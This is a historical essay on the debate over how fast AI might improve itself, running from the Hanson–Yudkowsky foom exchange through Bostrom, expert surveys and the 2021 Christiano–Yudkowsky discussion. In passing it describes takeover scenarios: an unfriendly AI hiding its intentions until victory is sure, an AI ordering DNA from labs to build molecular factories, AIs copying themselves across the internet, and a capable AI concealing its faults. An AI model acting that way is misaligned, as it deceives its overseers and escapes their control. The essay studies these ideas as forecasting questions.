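Hanson put the word "won" in quotation marks and said that the side with the more contrarian view usually gains in such debates, as he had against the economist Bryan Caplan. Yudkowsky lost thirteen votes and Hanson seven, but it is possible that nobody changed sides, since these people may have become undecided or gone home. One reader who had listened to the recording said that the number of undecided people had gone up. The first vote is perhaps more interesting than the change, because an audience of traders and their guests split almost evenly before either man had spoken, although they may well have read the blog.

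LessWrong's readers did not all side with Yudkowsky either. One, who admitted to having been less sympathetic to Hanson beforehand, found him "hugely more effective", partly because he summarised each argument fairly before answering it. Another joked about how well Hanson might have done if his position had been correct. A third thought Hanson had shown that Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk was too high. Others tried to defend a local takeoff without assuming that it would start with a small team in a basement. One suggested that if AIs about as capable as chimpanzees were common, a single group might secretly take the short step to human level. Another suggested a government project, noting that the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and that four years would be a very long lead in an intelligence explosion. Hanson's arguments about small firms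 that need to trade apply much less to a superpower.

Nobody seems to have polled the readers of either blog. During the original debate, commenters under Yudkowsky's post on hard takeoff included firm supporters, people who thought that complexity would outgrow an AI's ability to understand itself, and Goetz, who wrote that "most of us agree it's possible" and wanted other scenarios considered too. Outside the community, at least one economist thought that Hanson had won the debate on rapid gains in ability. In a reply to Yudkowsky published by Econlib (2016), the economist still agreed that an unfriendly AI might hide its intentions until it was sure of victory.

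### Goertzel and the transhumanists

The institute's view met more resistance among people who had followed it for years. In October 2010 Goertzel described his own AI project on his blog. Many commenters told him that if he succeeded without a proof of safety he would kill everyone, and one compared this to the Holocaust. He answered on 29 October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), where he gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race against its will.

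Goertzel was no outsider. The institute had helped to fund his OpenCog project in 2008, he had held the title of its Director of Research, and he was still one of its advisers. Yet he said he had never found a clear argument for the Scary Idea written down anywhere, though he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had published on the subject. So he assembled one from things he had heard people say:

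1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not care about humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift away from them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from a design without a proof of safety will very probably produce an AI that doesn't respect our right to exist.

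He found the first reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He was less dismissive of a hard takeoff than the title suggests. He thought one was possible and didn't know how to estimate the odds, but he considered it very unlikely before an AI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. He expected the path to that point to be "somewhat gradual".

Goertzel wanted to build artificial toddlers, robot maids and scientists' helpers, study how they behaved, and develop a theory of AI ethics from the results. His whole research plan depended on the assumption that a takeoff could begin only at human level, so that everything built before then would be safe to study. Yudkowsky believed that a seed AI could take off from well below human level, which would make the plan reckless. They had disagreed about this in 2002, when Goertzel argued that an AI would understand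 people before it understood code, and by 2010 neither had found any evidence that could settle it.

Goertzel also wrote that most other knowledgeable futurists who had come into close contact with the institute's view rejected the Scary Idea, and he named Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil. LessWrong readers questioned whether Bostrom belonged on that list. Goertzel was glad that only "a rather small subset of the futurist community" believed the idea. His claim is also weak evidence of how many people expected a hard takeoff, because the Scary Idea is a conclusion from four premises. Hanson, for example, rejected a local hard takeoff and also thought that a proof of safety would probably not help if one happened.

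On LessWrong, Goertzel complained that when he asked people connected with the institute why his system would kill everybody, they said the argument was very complicated and that he would understand it if he read the site. One reader had read much of the site and agreed with what he had read about rationality, but still could not see what Goertzel and Hanson were supposed to be missing. Another said he took Goertzel no more seriously than he took young earth creationists.

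Two weeks after the essay, Michael Anissimov, who worked for the institute, argued for a rapid takeoff on the Extropians' successor list. He listed things an AI could do that people cannot, such as staying awake permanently, shifting computing power from one part of its mind to another, absorbing new hardware and copying itself. He had talked to more than 500 transhumanists, and he said that the details were open to interesting debate but that "most transhumanists just seem to dismiss the conversation out of hand". He predicted that most replies would ignore his points and call the idea implausible.

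Samantha Atkins, a programmer of thirty years' experience who had taken part in the 2003 argument on SL4, objected that this amounted to calling people lazy or stupid before they had spoken. She then answered Anissimov's points one by one. In *Hard Takeoff*, Atkins (2010) argued that an AI modelled on the brain might inherit the brain's limits, including knowledge so entangled with everything else that one mind can't pass it to another. She also saw no reason why a general intelligence would have a special sense for code. Anissimov had compared this sense to the parts of a lizard's brain that judge other lizards. Atkins replied that evolution had built those parts, and that an AI would have an equivalent only if someone deliberately designed it.

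They also argued over a paper in which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro claimed that even a chess-playing robot would try to copy itself and gather resources, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them. Atkins thought that a machine interested only in chess would never learn enough about the world to do this, and that if it did, it would also find reasons to question its devotion to chess. Her first point is fair for narrow programs. Her second assumes that a machine which understands other values would want to adopt them, and Anissimov had no reason to grant that. She mostly conceded that an AI could draw a lot of power from other computers over the internet.

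Anissimov's 500 conversations were not a survey, and advocates often feel ignored. But as someone affiliated with the institute, he had no obvious reason to understate its support, and Goertzel, a critic of the institute's position, reported much the same. If both are roughly right, most transhumanists in 2010 did not expect a hard takeoff, though many people around the institute did.

### The 2013 collection

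Most people who came to the debate later read it in the book the institute published in 2013 under its new name, MIRI. LessWrong's page on the debate, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, recommends the book as the best resource for most new readers. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group, called the exchange "the famous Foom Debate" and directed people to the 2011 transcript and video.

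MIRI kept Hanson's side of the debate in the book. He wrote the first four chapters and has more posts in the main part than Yudkowsky does. But the editors kept only comments by the authors, and linked to the original posts for the rest. The book therefore omits Goetz's objection to the keyhole argument, along with comments from other readers who doubted or defended it. This makes a discussion among many people look like a debate between Hanson, Yudkowsky and two guests.

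The editors also placed the June posts after ten posts from November, so an argument Hanson had made five months earlier appears to come in the middle of the debate. They changed the title of Yudkowsky's June post from "Optimization and the Singularity" to "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's argument is dated 10 November, although it quotes a post from 18 November. These are small matters, but the original posts are a more reliable guide to who was answering whom.

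The end of the book is less balanced. Three short posts by Hanson, about sixteen pages in all, follow the debate, along with the Jane Street transcript and a summary by Kaj Sotala. The last 150 pages or so are Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", written in 2013, with no reply from Hanson. The foreword, too, says that the debate was in particular about whether AIs could improve themselves very quickly. But Hanson had said their main difference was over whether a single AI could suddenly overpower everyone else. A reader who starts from the foreword could easily think he expected slow change.

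LessWrong's members had already begun to treat the exchange as part of Yudkowsky's collected writings. *[SEQ RERUN] Emulations Go Foom* introduced Hanson's scenario about brain emulations as the next instalment in a series in which members reread "Eliezer Yudkowsky's old posts" together, one a day.

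## Papers, a book and the first surveys, 2010 to 2014

Between 2010 and 2014, several writers restated the case for an intelligence explosion to readers who had never read the mailing lists or the blogs. To publish in a philosophy journal or with a university press, they had to set out definitions and premises, and they weakened or dropped some of the bolder claims. The first polls that give any idea of how many people expected a fast takeoff also date from these years.

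### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, became interested in these ideas as a student. He returned to them when he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. He thought academics had neglected the subject, perhaps because it seemed speculative, and had left it to internet forums, popular books and the institute's workshops. In *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), he acknowledged that others had discussed his main themes many times. He wanted to state the argument precisely enough that an opponent would have to say which premise was false.

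He distinguished three levels of ability. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

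Each step assumes no interruption, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. The second step covers the passage through the human range of intelligence, which Good had mentioned only in an aside. His 1965 reasoning supports the third step.

Chalmers took "soon after" to mean "within decades". He thought "within years" would not be unreasonable, and noted that some people would say "within days" for the last step, but he preferred a conservative figure. His premises would still be true if AI took forty years to get from human level to superintelligence, so someone who expected a soft takeoff could accept the whole argument. Chalmers kept self-improvement as the cause of takeoff but did not commit to a fast one. His premises also don't cover whether one project would outgrow all the others, which was Hanson and Yudkowsky's main disagreement in 2008.

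Chalmers also separated the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster processors and then use them to design the next ones sooner. Either explosion could happen without the other, but people on the lists had often treated them as the same thing. Yudkowsky's example of ever-shorter doublings is a speed explosion, though by 2010 he had marked the essay containing his original version as obsolete. Chalmers traced the speed explosion argument back to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

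The journal later published 26 commentaries, and Chalmers replied to them in 2012 in a second paper titled *The Singularity*. He identified the key premise as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. He had suggested in 2010 that denying this premise might be the most promising way to resist the argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on it. The first large academic discussion of the intelligence explosion therefore did little to test the premise on which the explosion's speed depends.

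### Yudkowsky's three scenarios

Sandberg, who had argued against a runaway leader in 1998, reviewed the existing models of technological acceleration in 2010. He found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Some models predicted very fast growth. In Hanson's, brain emulations do skilled work and the world economy doubles within months. But these models left out agents that are smarter than any human and invent still smarter ones. Sandberg thought modelling such agents might be the most important problem in the field and also the hardest, because it seemed to require at least some way of bounding how fast superhuman minds could grow.

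In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quoted Sandberg's conclusion and tried to define the missing problem. He recommended a 2012 survey paper, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, both as a short overview of the wider debate and for its answers to people who thought an intelligence explosion impossible in principle, for example because of Gödel's theorem. His own question was how much a mind gains by working to improve itself, and whether that gain is enough to keep the process going.

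He described three possibilities, using the letter *k* from reactor physics for the return on each unit invested:

- Fizzle (*k* below 1): most problems need exponentially more computing for each further gain, so an AI that spends an amount of work *w* on itself gets back only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the return is 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the return to 6.915, and reinvesting again adds almost nothing. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one.
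- Combustion (*k* slightly above 1): AIs join a world economy that already grows roughly exponentially. The growth rate rises gradually, and no single AI matters much beside seven billion people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, and noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.
- Explosion (*k* well above 1, with quick returns): humans have never been able to use the profits of farming or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so it should grow much faster than human societies have.

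Yudkowsky also improved on his 2008 comparison with Fermi's reactor, which had been a poor guide to how long a takeoff would last. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of 1.0006 more, but about 0.6% of these were delayed because they came from the decay of fission products. Without the delayed neutrons, the ratio would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. Because the reaction depended on them, it took two minutes to double. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given a ratio of 1.0006 on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of an AI takeoff would similarly depend on whether the AI could reinvest its gains immediately, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing computers, or had to wait for someone to build a chip factory.

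In the explosion scenario, the AI doesn't have to wait. Once it has used up the quick gains, it is clever enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver in 72 hours, and uses the products to build molecular factories. This expands on Bostrom's 1998 answer to More, that a superintelligence would soon develop its own nanotechnology. Yudkowsky doesn't show that the chemistry would work so quickly.

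He was more careful than he had been on the blog. He wrote that he intended no argument by analogy, that each scenario brought in many extra assumptions, and that precise calculations were probably out of reach. He treated the question of one AI or many separately. In 2008 he had argued that a smooth takeoff needed diminishing returns of exactly the right size. He still defended a hard takeoff, but now called the size of the returns an open problem, and proposed that each side write down the curve it assumed and say which historical facts would refute it.

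### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. One of its chapters asks how long a machine would take to get from human level to radical superintelligence. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* explains, Bostrom called the takeoff slow if this took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. He then modelled the speed as a fraction:

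rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given amount of effort. The formula is true by definition and would fit a takeoff of any length, so Bostrom's forecast comes entirely from his claims about the two quantities.

Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise in two stages. First, a machine that reached human level would attract money and researchers. Later, it would pass what he called the crossover, after which it would contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else did. From then on, making the system smarter would also make it better at improving itself.

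To estimate recalcitrance, Bostrom compared several ways of raising intelligence. Better diet and public health have steeply diminishing returns. Organisations are also hard to improve, since the world becomes only a few percent more productive each year despite the enormous effort people put into them. Recalcitrance might be much lower for AI. Researchers might find one missing insight after everything else was ready, a machine that had learned to read could absorb the whole internet, and its owners could buy more hardware.

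Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and that nobody could exclude a slow one. Since "moderate" includes takeoffs of several years, this is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's "fraction of a second" in 1998 or his "weeks or hours" in 2008. In the next chapter, Bostrom discussed whether one project would gain overwhelming power. The claims that people on the lists had grouped together as "hard takeoff" were now separate, so a reader could accept some and reject others.

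The guide's writer laid out the argument in ten steps and did not think it held, mainly because of the gap between human level and the crossover. Suppose Google made its search engine 10% faster to use. If its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive about 1.0005 times as fast. Google's product feeds back into Google's work, but the company is nowhere near the crossover. Bostrom had not estimated how far a human-level AI would be from it.

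One participant in the group argued that the supposed easy gains would be used up before an AI reached human level. The AI would presumably have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read well, and its builders would already have bought cheap hardware if hardware helped. Another participant replied that the ability to use such resources might appear all at once, but conceded that someone would then have to explain the jump.

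The guide also includes a small test of the idea that attention speeds up research. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis. If optimisation power works as Bostrom suggested, progress should have sped up too, but several measures followed surprisingly straight lines. One technology is not much evidence, and money may take many years to have an effect, although Bostrom's argument requires a quick one.

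### The choice of exponent

A worked example shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Suppose that an AI has passed the crossover and that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, then

dI/dt = cI

and the solution is *I* = *I*₀e^(ct), where *I*₀ is the starting level. This is ordinary exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time of about 0.69/*c*.

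Now suppose instead that recalcitrance falls as the AI gets smarter, so that doubling its intelligence makes each further gain half as hard. Then

dI/dt = cI²

The easiest way to solve this is to follow 1/*I*, which falls at the constant rate *c*. It starts at 1/*I*₀ and reaches zero at time 1/(*cI*₀), when *I* becomes infinite. In reality something would break down first, but the AI would already have changed beyond recognition.

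Both cases in the table start at *I* = 1 with *c* = 0.1 per year. The table also includes a third case, in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence.

| Recalcitrance | Equation | 1 year | 5 years | 9 years | 9.9 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with *I* | dI/dt = c | 1.100 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Constant | dI/dt = cI | 1.105 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 2.72 |
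| Falls as *I* rises | dI/dt = cI² | 1.111 | 2.00 | 10 | 100 | Infinite |

After a year the three AIs differ in intelligence by about 1%, which no test could detect. After ten years one AI's intelligence has doubled and another's has become infinite. All three follow Bostrom's formula and differ only in whether the exponent on *I* is 0, 1 or 2. Saying that recalcitrance is probably low doesn't settle the exponent, because a low but constant recalcitrance still gives exponential growth.

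The constant *c* also matters, as it did in Yudkowsky's 2008 argument. The explosive case in the table takes nine years to grow tenfold, while exponential growth with *c* = 10 per year doubles every 25 days.

### Objections from Tomasik, Hanson and Hall

Brian Tomasik, a former Microsoft engineer who writes about reducing suffering, wrote similar equations shortly before he learned of Bostrom's chapter. He reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that the two texts were surprisingly alike, even in their use of the symbols dI/dt. But Bostrom thought an intelligence explosion was likely, while Tomasik expected a soft takeoff.

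Tomasik started from a common argument that people will improve AI at a steady rate until AIs take over the work and growth becomes exponential. He pointed out that exponential growth could be slower than steady growth for a long time. For example, if both start at 1, a curve that grows by 5% a year takes about 90 years to overtake a line that rises by 1 each year. He also asked why self-improvement should be easier than what programmers already do. People currently improve programs far less intelligent than themselves, while a human-level AI would have to improve something as intelligent as itself without a better mind to copy, a difference he compared to that between catching up with a market leader and being the leader.

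That is a good reason to doubt that growth would jump at the moment AIs took over. It is a weaker reason to expect slow growth afterwards, since AI workers could run faster than people and copy themselves. Tomasik granted this and called speed and copying perhaps the strongest arguments for a takeoff that looks rapid to humans. But he thought any rich and technically advanced group near the frontier would have the same advantages, so these advantages would not necessarily put one project far ahead.

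He answered Bostrom's claims about recalcitrance in turn:

- The missing insight: he knew of hardly any precedent in AI. Even neural networks had arrived in stages, and the best innovations might halve an error rate. The nearest example he could find of a single decisive step was nuclear weapons.
- Reading the internet: before a machine could read like a ten-year-old, an earlier one would have read like a six-year-old, and its owners would already have put it to work on the internet.
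- More money: an arms race might multiply funding by 10 or 50, which would turn one human-level AI into 50. He also expected companies and armies to invest heavily well before human level.

All three replies assume that AI abilities arrive gradually and that people use each one as it arrives. If so, the world would adapt to many partial AIs before a complete one existed. Tomasik thought that going from human-level AI to something much smarter than all of humanity would take at least years and perhaps decades. He was not entirely reassured, because he thought even a human-level AI might take over without a "foom", by spreading copies of itself across the internet.

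Hanson reviewed Bostrom's book in a post called "I Still Don't Get Foom", where he again doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of the world. In the passages Tomasik quoted, Hanson said that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen a choice of architecture "make a huge difference, relative to other reasonable architecture choices". He argued that to be much better at learning in general, a project would have to be much better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning, which is hard for a small team. His experience is relevant, but it had ended twenty years earlier and covered only the designs people had tried by then.

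John Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, had published a different reason for expecting a slower takeoff. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), he asked whether there is a level of intelligence above which a mind can keep improving itself without limit. Half a century of experience with learning programs suggested that there isn't, because all of them, including Lenat's, eventually stopped improving. The best evidence for such a level was the scientific community. Individual scientists get stuck in their ways, but science as a whole has kept learning and has no obvious limit.

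Hall inferred that runaway improvement was possible but would need a community of AIs, each as capable as a research scientist. He expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", which put him on Goertzel's side of the old argument about whether an AI would master code early. He also thought that matching one person would take one of the world's ten or so largest supercomputers, and that programmers would need years to fix the bugs.

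By Hall's own figures, though, the delay would be short. He calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, a machine of the same cost would run it a thousand times as fast as a person thinks, and could do a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. A community of such machines would then be affordable. His argument fits a slow decade followed by a fast takeoff about as well as it fits a slow takeoff throughout.

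Hall also argued that an AI would have to outpace a world economy of seven billion people to become a superpower by improving itself, and that it would do better to specialise and sell its services. Tomasik found this point more convincing. It is close to Hanson's case from 2008, and it concerns the locality of a takeoff more than its speed.

Tomasik also described how he came to hold his views. He discovered Yudkowsky's work in 2006 and for a long time leaned towards his view of AI, "because I respect his opinions and didn't ponder the details too closely". In early 2014 a friend argued that computing power was a severe limit on human-level minds, and that AI would therefore advance slowly and spread through society. Tomasik read more and came to agree.

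### The expert surveys

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports an early poll of 35 people, about 41% of those present, at a conference on machine intelligence that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) held in Oxford in January 2011. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. The form had no question about what would happen next, so the survey doesn't show how many respondents thought like Bostrom and how many like Tomasik, and it is not evidence of a consensus on takeoff.

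Two of the survey's questions bear indirectly on takeoff. Respondents thought industry, universities and the military more likely to build the first human-level AI than a small independent group, which is some evidence against the idea that a few people in a basement would build it. Asked what milestone would make them expect human-level AI within five years, several named a machine as intelligent as a mouse, rat, dog or monkey. They apparently expected fast progress up to human level, but not necessarily beyond it. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the respondents were few and self-selected, and advised taking the results with "a large grain of salt".

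For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups about takeoff in an online questionnaire in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine able to do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents to suppose that such a machine existed and estimate how likely it was that some machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty.

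| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
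| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

Two years is long enough to include any hard takeoff and some slower ones, so the typical respondent gave a hard takeoff at most a 10% chance. Even at the conferences on artificial general intelligence, where people were committed to building human-level machines, the median was only 15%. If these answers are representative, none of the four groups had a consensus that a hard takeoff was likely.

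Respondents did not agree much on a slow takeoff either. The median probability they gave to superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI ranged from 50% among the most-cited authors to 90% at the general-intelligence conferences, so many prominent researchers doubted it would come even that soon. The mean for two years was 19%, nearly twice the median, which suggests that a minority gave much higher numbers. Bostrom was more inclined than most respondents to expect a quick takeoff, although his "moderate" category allows for more than two years.

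The combined figures depend heavily on who replied. The conferences on general intelligence supplied 72 of the 170 responses, because 65% of their participants answered, compared with 10% of the Greek association's members. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which the first two groups came, so those participants knew who was asking. Some sceptics refused on principle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, wrote that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire".

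To find out whether such refusals mattered, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and got three answers. These did not suggest that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did, but three answers are too few to be sure, and the comparison did not cover takeoff.

The survey is much better evidence about AI researchers in 2013 than about the people in this history. It did not sample LessWrong's readers or former subscribers to the Extropians list and SL4. Some may have attended the Oxford conferences, but the results don't separate them from other respondents. A single poll also can't show whether people changed their minds after joining a group or already held their views. This one came some fifteen years too late to measure opinion at the time of Hanson's discussion with Vinge. It does show that anyone who expected a hard takeoff in 2013 disagreed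 with most of the researchers who answered.

### Takeoff views and years of software work

Tomasik took a less formal approach. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he charted the takeoff views of 23 named people, including himself, against a rough estimate of how long each had worked on commercial software. He first drew the chart in 2014 and added to it later.

Several people with long careers in software expected gradual change. Dean Horak, who had 37 years of experience, thought AI would arrive in increments and become part of people's lives along the way. Matt Mahoney, who had 30, wrote that there was "no shortcut, like recursive self improvement". Yudkowsky had about two and a half years of software work, and Tomasik found no industrial software projects by Bostrom. But the pattern had exceptions. Bill Gates, whom Tomasik credited with about 20 years, largely agreed with Bostrom, while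 Christiano, still a graduate student, thought a sudden jump to superhuman AI very unlikely.

Tomasik did not claim that the chart was conclusive. He had compiled it in a few hours from people whose opinions he happened to know. He had no direct statement from the entrepreneur Elon Musk about takeoff speed, so he inferred a position from Musk's forecast that human-level AI would arrive soon and his evident worry about it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist on the chart, questioned whether long experience helps at all, since people can be too close to a technology to see where it is going. He had asked rooms full of accountants whether blockchain threatened their jobs and got blank stares.

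Experience was also correlated with age and affiliation. Tomasik saw two loose camps, each of which thought the other badly misguided. People around MIRI and FHI gave a relatively high probability to a hard takeoff and were mostly in their twenties and thirties. People in Humanity+ and other transhumanist organisations leaned towards a soft takeoff, and more of them were in their forties and fifties. The chart can't show whether years of programming, age or social circle explains the difference in views, but the division matches what Goertzel and Anissimov had reported from opposite sides in 2010.

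A single point on a chart also can't show changes of emphasis. Goertzel wrote in 2010 that a hard takeoff was possible, and in 2011 that his own OpenCog design very likely had the properties needed for one. In 2014 he called a takeoff in five minutes "pretty unlikely" and expected a "semi-hard" one lasting a few years, a term he had used on SL4 in 2003. Loosemore had told Tomasik that he expected a rapid takeoff. In 2019 Loosemore wrote that he belonged at about the same place on the chart as Goertzel, and Tomasik moved him there.

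## The move towards gradual takeoff after 2018 and the dispute that followed

On 24 February 2018, Paul Christiano, one of the sceptics on Tomasik's chart, published his reasons for doubting a sudden jump in an essay called "Takeoff speeds". Scott Alexander, a blogger who had followed the 2008 debate as a reader, wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that the "gradualist torch" had passed from Hanson to Christiano. Hanson had expected brain emulations to come first, and by then machine learning was progressing much faster than brain scanning.

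### World output as the measure

Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. This definition depends on how much AI changes the economy before growth becomes explosive, so nobody has to decide when a machine counts as human-level.

"Slow" is a misleading word for Christiano's scenario, which is a soft takeoff at the quick end of the range. World output had been growing by 3 or 4% a year, which doubles it in about twenty years. Doubling it in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and Christiano thought the passage from visible upheaval to extremely powerful AI would take only a few years. One LessWrong reader objected that "slow takeoff" suggested science fiction in which robots have been walking around for decades. Richard Ngo,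 an AI researcher who criticised the essay in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, noted that Christiano's takeoff was still much faster than any mainstream view predicted.

Christiano's main argument was that a slightly worse version of most technologies is easier to build and nearly as useful, so if many people are trying to build something, somebody will build the worse version first. Before anyone has an AI that can remake the world, someone should therefore have one that can almost do so, and its effects would already be enormous. He likewise argued that if an investor could pay for an AI able to take over the world, somebody else could have spent half as much six months earlier on one that merely transformed it, and made six months of "absurd profits".

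This argument holds only if many capable people are working on the same thing and a slightly worse AI is almost as useful. Yudkowsky's old example of humans and chimpanzees is a problem for the second condition, because a small change to the brain seems to have made an enormous difference. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for a long time, whereas AI companies constantly look for such changes. Alexander compared evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. Sales leap overnight when the chief executive finally sets one up, but only because the company had neglected sales until then.

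A reader asked whether this also explained the difference between an average person and John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size. Christiano thought it did, though less well, because evolution had come closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees. Yudkowsky first responded that he did not see why the fact that evolution had not selected for scientific ability answered the observation that hominids had got better at science so quickly. A colleague reposted this response in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*. Yudkowsky hoped to write a fuller reply soon, and did so three and a half years later.

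### Jumps in older technologies

Christiano's claim about ordinary technology can be checked against history. Katja Grace, who had written the reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, led a research group, AI Impacts, that looked for sudden jumps in past technologies. For each measure of progress, the researchers calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate a single event had delivered. Grace (2020) reported on 37 trends. Ten events had clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five had brought between ten and a hundred years. The project's main page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), was last substantially updated in April 2020 and also counts 53 events whose jumps were smaller or less certain.

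One of the ten was the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War. It fired shells about six times as high as any earlier human-made object, but it was not much use as a weapon, which shows that a jump on one measure need not matter much to the world. Another was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes were already much faster than ships but could not fly far enough, so when one could, the record crossing time fell abruptly. The flight is better evidence for Yudkowsky, because a gradual improvement in range produced a sudden change in what people could do.

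AI Impacts (2019) warned that its researchers had no formal procedure for choosing cases and had deliberately looked for technologies likely to contain jumps, so finding ten in 37 does not mean that about a quarter of all technologies jump. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumed that a third of these would survive closer study, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%, and said that even this was probably too high. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, later suggested that the chance for AI might be as low as 5%. He reasoned that AI involves nothing like the new physics behind nuclear weapons, that researchers had already worked on it for sixty years, and that a hard takeoff requires the jump to come near human level, not just at any point in AI's development.

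AI Impacts reached a similar view in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can. The researchers thought a large jump was unlikely for a technology they knew nothing particular about, and found the arguments that AGI is special "uncompelling, but not decisively so". This puts the burden of proof on people who expect a jump, but anyone who thinks intelligence is unlike ships and guns has no reason to accept the low starting estimate.

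Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, questioned how much of the case for danger depended on a sudden takeoff. In a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in their classic arguments, pictured something like a "brain in a box", where the world has only fairly limited AI until one project produces a system that can do nearly everything. If abilities instead arrive piece by piece, Garfinkel argued, weaker systems should show milder versions of the same faults, and people would have the time and motive to correct them. He also thought that what is true of most possible minds is weak evidence about the minds engineers will choose to build. Garfinkel did not conclude that AI was safe. His argument about correcting early faults assumes that people can see them, but Yudkowsky expected a capable AI to hide them.

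### The exchange of September 2021

Yudkowsky's full reply came on 14 September 2021. At Ngo's request, he spent nearly five hours typing comments on Christiano's essay into a chat channel. Christiano then joined him, and they argued until after midnight. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) agree that weaker systems will come before stronger ones, but disagree about how much earlier the weaker ones will come and how much they will matter.

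Yudkowsky thought that "before" could mean an hour. Somebody did build a nearly critical nuclear pile before the first critical one, but only just before, and it produced hardly any power. He knew of no company with 95% of Amazon's ideas and 10% of its value, and no forerunner of Bitcoin that handled a tenth as many transactions. He accused Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default and then showing only that each argument against it could be wrong. He pointed out that someone could write the same kind of essay with fast takeoff as the default. This is a fair complaint about the essay's structure, though the record of other technologies did support Christiano.

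Christiano's best argument that night concerned the moment when AI takes over its own development. Suppose people need a year to double the quality of AI. If AI's own contribution grows steadily, it should overtake theirs when AI would also need about a year to do this. Christiano asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds. Yudkowsky replied that he could not say when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution, and he doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research.

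The argument gives good reason to expect a doubling time of a year rather than weeks at the crossing point, provided AI's contribution grows steadily. It gives much less reason to expect a long takeoff. Christiano spoke of doubling times falling from twelve months to six and then three. If they kept halving, all the doublings after the crossing would fit into two years. Much of his "slow" takeoff therefore happens before the crossing, while people are still doing most of the research.

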